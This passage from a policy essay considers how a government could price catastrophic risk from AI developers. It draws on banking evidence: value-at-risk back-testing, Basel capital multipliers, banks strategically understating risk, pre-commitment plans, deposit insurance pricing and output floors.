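An insurer acting alone would want to avoid the loss in the middle column. But the developer could cover that loss many times over, perhaps by overpaying the same insurer for ordinary property cover, and the two would split the saving at the taxpayer's expense. The Gujarat rules might also help here. If the government chose the insurer at random, the developer couldn't shop around for one willing to collude, though it could still try to bribe the one it got.

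The insurer would also rely on information about the risk from the developer, which would fill in the application form. Unlike a survey agency, an insurer can demand documents and refuse to pay a customer that lied. But it will investigate only as much as its own share of the loss justifies. If it covered 1% of the loss, discovering that the risk was 0.5% rather than 0.1% would be worth $40 million a year to the insurer and about $4 billion to the government.

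An insurer may not have enough capital to cover a larger share. If an insurer with $20 billion took on a $200 billion share, a catastrophe would bankrupt it and leave most of that share unpaid, so it would price the risk as if its share were 2%. This would move the judgment-proof problem from the developer to its insurer. Terrorism insurance avoids this partly by spreading losses across many insurers. Webel puts terrorism premiums in 2019 at $3.7 billion, or 1.7% of all premiums in the covered lines, so the first losses that insurers have to bear would total about $44 billion if an attack hit every one of them.

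In his 2024 paper, Trout preferred to indemnify developers directly, because cutting out insurers would let the government set the developers' incentives itself. That choice also gives up the insurer's price. He is now more open on the point, and his call for research fellows lists a comparison between insuring the labs and reinsuring their insurers among the projects he wants done. In their joint article, Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have to price risk accurately to make a profit, but they concede that nobody yet has good risk models for frontier AI. (All three have worked for the start-up that is trying to build them.)

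For now, there are hardly any insurance prices that a government could use to estimate catastrophic risk. The largest insurance limit mentioned earlier was $50 million, for errors by AI models. An insurer that mistook a 0.5% chance of paying out that sum for 0.1% would lose $200,000 a year on average, which might not cover the salary of one specialist to improve the estimate. The premium also mostly reflects how often ordinary AI products make expensive mistakes, so a government couldn't infer the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from it.

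## What have banks done when their own risk estimates set their capital costs?

Since the late 1990s, large banks have used their own models to measure the risk of their trading, and the results have determined how many billions of dollars of shareholders' money must fund it. This is the largest case of a firm's own risk estimate setting its costs. Regulators have mostly kept using these estimates and tried to police them.

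### From an estimate to a requirement

The estimate, called value at risk, is the loss a bank expects its trading to exceed on only one day in 100. A bank that reports $100 million expects to lose more than that on two or three days a year. The Basel Committee, a forum of the world's main banking regulators, agreed in 1996 on how to turn this figure into a capital requirement. The bank multiplies it by about 3.2 to get a ten-day loss, then multiplies the result by three. A daily value at risk of $100 million therefore requires about $950 million of capital.

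Unlike an indemnity fee, capital stays in the bank. It comes from shareholders, not depositors or lenders, so it absorbs losses first, and shareholders usually want a higher return than lenders do. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Among these banks, the requirement averaged about $1.7 billion in 2008 and ranged from $179 million to $4.6 billion. A bank that reported a value at risk 20% too low would have had a requirement 20% lower.

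### The penalty for too many bad days

Regulators discourage banks from understating risk by comparing their estimates with their actual results, which regulators call back-testing. Each day the bank loses more than its value at risk counts as an exception. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days, and a bank with more than four has to hold extra capital, which is in practice a scoring penalty.

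The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set the original zones, and the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the current ones. The current multipliers are smaller because they apply to a stricter measure, the average loss on the worst days, but the penalties are proportionally almost the same.

| Exceptions in a year | Zone | Original multiplier | Current multiplier | Extra capital |
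|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | none |
| 5 | Yellow (now amber) | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

The Committee chose these increases to bring the bank back to the capital that an accurate model would have required, with nothing added as a punishment. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the estimate on 2% of days instead of 1%. If trading results follow a bell curve, the correct figure is about 14% larger than the estimate, and raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 roughly makes up the difference.

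The same assumption gives the capital that a bank would hold if it understated its value at risk every year:

| Understatement | Expected exceptions a year | Multiplier | Capital, as a multiple of true ten-day value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 8 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| 25% | 10 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 31 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

A bank that understates its risk by 20% or 25% saves capital until the exceptions add up, and then breaks even. A bank that understates its risk by half can hold a third less capital for as long as regulators let it use the model. The main deterrent to large understatements is therefore losing permission to use the model. Under the current standard, a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch to the regulators' formula.

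A harsher multiplier would punish many honest banks. By the Committee's figures, an accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year, and a model that understates risk by nearly a fifth has about a 13% chance of staying in the green zone.

The count also ignores the size of the losses. A position that loses $1 billion on one day in 200 and nothing on the others adds nothing to a 99% value at risk, because it loses money on fewer than 1% of days. Partly for this reason, regulators have since moved the capital calculation to the average loss on the worst days. A 99% measure of yearly losses would likewise miss a catastrophe with a 0.5% chance of happening each year.

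### When capital is short

The delay matters most to a bank in trouble. Suppose a bank with the average requirement of $1.7 billion pays 20 cents a year for each dollar of capital in a crisis and 5 cents a year afterwards. Understating its risk by 20% during the crisis reduces the capital it needs by about $333 million, which saves it $67 million. If it reports honestly the next year but faces the higher multiplier for eight exceptions, it needs about $417 million of extra capital, which costs only $21 million. If capital had cost 5 cents in both years, understating would have saved $17 million, less than the $21 million it cost the next year.

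Begley and colleagues looked for this pattern in 497 quarterly reports from 2002 to 2013. They counted exceptions, the days when a bank's loss exceeded its reported value at risk. Exceptions are a good measure of understatement because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, so its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in 100. The study compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. By the study's rough calculation, that corresponds to understating value at risk by about 20%.

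The effect was strongest in the worst periods. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers failed, the same fall in equity was associated with more than four extra exceptions. In the calm years from 2002 to 2006, banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter, when an accurate model would have produced 0.63, so they were probably overstating their risk to stay clear of the yellow zone.

Begley and colleagues also compared banks in the yellow and green zones. A bank that already expects to end up in the yellow zone has less to lose from further exceptions than one just inside the green zone. Banks in the yellow group averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 in the green group. This evidence is weaker than it looks because only 24 of the 445 observations were in the yellow group, and a bank with a bad model would have many exceptions both before and after. Begley and colleagues reply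 that model quality is unlikely to change sharply right where the penalty starts.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

Germany's adoption of new Basel rules in 2007 came closer to an experiment. The rules let banks calculate their capital requirements using their own estimates of each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 German banks that chose to do so. These banks moved their loans onto the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. They also had to estimate default risks for portfolios still awaiting approval, but those estimates didn't affect their capital requirements.

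A company could therefore borrow from one bank whose estimate affected its capital requirement and from another whose estimate didn't. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. They were below the actual default rate every year from 2008 to 2012. The other estimates matched the actual rate in the first year and were slightly too high afterwards.

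This evidence is directly relevant to AI developers because it compares similar firms' risk reports when those reports affect their costs and when they don't. It also suggests how much banks can understate risk even after supervisors have checked their models, which the banks had to have used internally for at least three years.

The gap was widest for the borrowers that the banks called safest. The capital formula is steepest for these borrowers, so a small cut in the estimated risk reduces required capital the most.

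| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults, relative to reports | Capital per €100 lent, using reports | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 9 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Some of this pattern would appear even if every bank were honest, because sorting loans by the reported figure puts accidental underestimates in the top row. But it would also put accidental overestimates in the bottom row, and defaults exceeded the estimates there too. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

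The understatement was concentrated in loans the banks made after the rules changed. They did not lower their risk estimates for existing loans, a change supervisors would have noticed. Banks with less capital also reported lower risks than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found the same thing in syndicated loans, which several banks share. Banks with less capital reported lower risks for the same loans, especially when the loans were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. These banks' estimates also explained less of the loan's interest rate, so they were less informative. The 2014 version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, reported differences in estimated default risk of up to one percentage point across whole portfolios.

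### Honest mistakes

Banks can also misestimate risk unintentionally. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks' estimates for the same syndicated loans. The banks' default estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically above or below the median, which looks more like random error than strategy. But many banks differed systematically in how much they expected to lose after a default, and this affected their capital requirements.

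Behn and colleagues consider how honest errors could produce low reports. For example, three banks might estimate a company's default risk at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7% when the true risk is 0.5%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it offers the best terms and makes the loan, and the regulator sees only the 0.3% estimate.

But an optimistic bank should also charge a lower interest rate, and the German banks charged a higher one. Their rates averaged 8.8% on the loans whose risk estimates set their capital costs and 7.9% on the others. This is good evidence that the banks knew the first group was riskier than they reported, but it isn't conclusive, because Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from company accounts and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

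Capital requirements were lower and losses were higher under the more flexible version of the rules, where banks also estimated their losses after a default. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that regulators tied banks to approved models that went out of date, because banks with more freedom should then have done better.

Banks can also understate risk by choosing a convenient method, which falls between lying and error. Regulators let banks pick how to simulate losses and how much past data to use. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative options. An AI developer could likewise pick the most reassuring of several defensible forecasting methods without writing down a number it thought was false. The triple damages for knowingly false claims would then be very hard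 to collect.

### Letting the bank name its own limit

Two Federal Reserve economists, Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, proposed doing without the models. *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997) analyses their plan, in which a bank states the most it expects to lose on trading over a period and holds that much capital. If it loses more, it pays a penalty known in advance. The Federal Reserve requested comment on the idea in the Federal Register (1995).

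The plan's scoring rule includes the money a bank saves by naming a low limit. Suppose that capital costs 5 cents per dollar a year, or 1.25 cents a quarter, and that the penalty is $1.25 for every dollar lost beyond the limit. Raising the limit by a dollar costs the bank 1.25 cents a quarter and saves it $1.25 in any quarter when its losses would have exceeded the limit. The cost equals the expected saving when the chance of exceeding the limit is 1%, so the bank does best by naming the loss it expects to exceed in one quarter out of 100.

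Say its quarterly results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100 million:

| Limit named | True chance of exceeding it | Cost of capital | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $233 million | 1% | $2.9 million | $0.4 million | $3.3 million |
| $165 million | 5% | $2.1 million | $2.6 million | $4.7 million |

The regulator doesn't need to understand the bank's model, and the penalty is small enough for the bank to pay. A loss slightly over the limit is normal for a bank in a bad quarter.

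A bank may be unable to pay the penalty after a large loss. A bank with $1 billion of equity that named a limit of $100 million and then lost $950 million would owe about $1.06 billion and have only $50 million left to pay it. Critics objected that the penalty would hit a bank when it was weakest, and would do least to deter a bank already close to failure, which can gamble with its depositors' money because the government insures them. A regulator facing a banking crisis would also be tempted to waive the penalty. American regulators adopted the Basel models in 1996 instead and never adopted pre-commitment.

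The penalty for an AI catastrophe would always be large. On a $1 trillion loss, it would be hundreds of billions of dollars, however well the developer had chosen its limit, so the strength of the threat would again depend on the most the government could collect.

### Can deposit insurance be fairly priced?

Deposit insurance is the closest thing in banking to an indemnity, since the government repays depositors when a bank fails and charges the bank a premium. A fair premium would equal the expected cost of the cover. Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor concluded in 1992 that when only the bank knows its risk, the government can't charge a fair premium in a competitive market unless the insurance contains a subsidy.

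The reasoning resembles that behind the limit on the net charge. A risky bank gains nothing from insurance at a fair premium. If it passes itself off as safe, it pays less than its cover costs, so it will do that unless passing as safe is expensive. Offering the low premium only to banks that hold a lot of capital would not deter risky banks in a perfectly competitive market, because capital there costs a bank no more than deposits do. Begley and colleagues conclude more generally that an uninformed regulator has to allow for the incentives of whoever holds the information.

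Xavier Freixas and Jean-Charles Rochet replied in 1998 that fair pricing is possible under broader assumptions, but not desirable. For example, suppose that insuring a safe bank costs the government $50 million a year and insuring a risky one costs $250 million. The government charges $50 million to a bank that holds an extra $10 billion of capital, which costs the bank $200 million a year, and $250 million to one that doesn't. The risky bank would pay $250 million either way, so it has no reason to lie. The premiums are fair, but the safe bank also pays $250 million, $200 million of it just to prove that it is safe.

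A flat premium of $150 million would raise the same revenue as the fair premiums and leave each bank $100 million better off. It would give neither bank a reason to become safer, but the fair premiums don't either, because each bank pays $250 million in total under them.

American deposit insurance has charged riskier banks more since 1993. It has identified them mostly from supervisors' ratings and balance-sheet figures, rather than by asking banks to estimate their own chance of failure.

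### Floors under the models

After the financial crisis, regulators limited how much banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets (the figure that sets its required capital) from falling below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard formula gives. The Committee also stopped banks from using the most flexible models for loans to large companies and set minimum values for some estimates.

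The floor does more than the minimum values. For the German loans with the lowest reported risks, the average estimate was 0.06%, which is already above the new minimum of 0.05%, while 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. If the standard formula required €8 for every €100 of such loans, the floor would require €5.80 instead of the €1.90 that the banks' estimates implied. The actual default rate called for €6.10. (The floor applies to the bank as a whole, so high estimates elsewhere could offset some of these low ones.)

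A bank below the floor gains nothing by lowering its estimates further, or by switching to safer loans that the standard formula treats the same as riskier ones. A floor on an indemnity fee would work the same way. If outside evidence put a developer's risk at 0.5%, a 72.5% floor would set its fee at no less than $3.6 billion. Reporting 0.1% would then save it $1.4 billion, compared with $4 billion without the floor. But a developer whose true risk was 0.1% would also have to pay $3.6 billion, and someone would have to produce the outside estimate.

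Countries are adopting the floor at different speeds. The European Union's 2024 legislation started it at 50% in 2025, raised it to 55% in 2026 and will raise it to 72.5% in 2030. Under the timetable regulators set in 2025, Britain will start in January 2027. In the United States, the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act already stops the largest banks from using models to go below the standard requirement.

In 2023, American regulators proposed a market-risk rule that would have largely dropped banks' internal models and raised the capital required for trading by as much as 70%, according to Federal Financial Analytics' *Market-Risk Capital Standards* (2023). They did not finalize the rule, and on 19 March 2026 they proposed a new package for banks of all sizes, according to a law firm's summary on Columbia Law School's blog.

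### A test every day

Regulators had plenty of evidence from banks that could have exposed the understated risk. A trading desk produces 250 results a year, and the German banks reported on tens of thousands of loans, some of which defaulted every year. Even so, supervisors who checked one model at a time approved the estimates, and it took economists with access to confidential data to measure the understatement.

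A regulator of AI developers would get one result a year from each. It would have to watch a developer for 250 years to collect as many observations as a bank's back-testing provides in one. In that time, a developer with a 0.5% annual risk would have a 29% chance of causing no catastrophe, and one with a 0.1% annual risk would have a 78% chance. Pooling ten developers would cut the wait to 25 years, but the regulator would be testing the average report and couldn't tell which developer had understated its risk.

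Frequent tests are also weak evidence about rare disasters. The banks' value-at-risk models passed almost every back-test from 2002 to 2006, but over the next three years the same banks' losses exceeded the models' estimates about 2.5 times as often as they would have if the models had been accurate. An AI developer's record of predicting small accidents well might be just as weak as evidence about its risk of a catastrophe.
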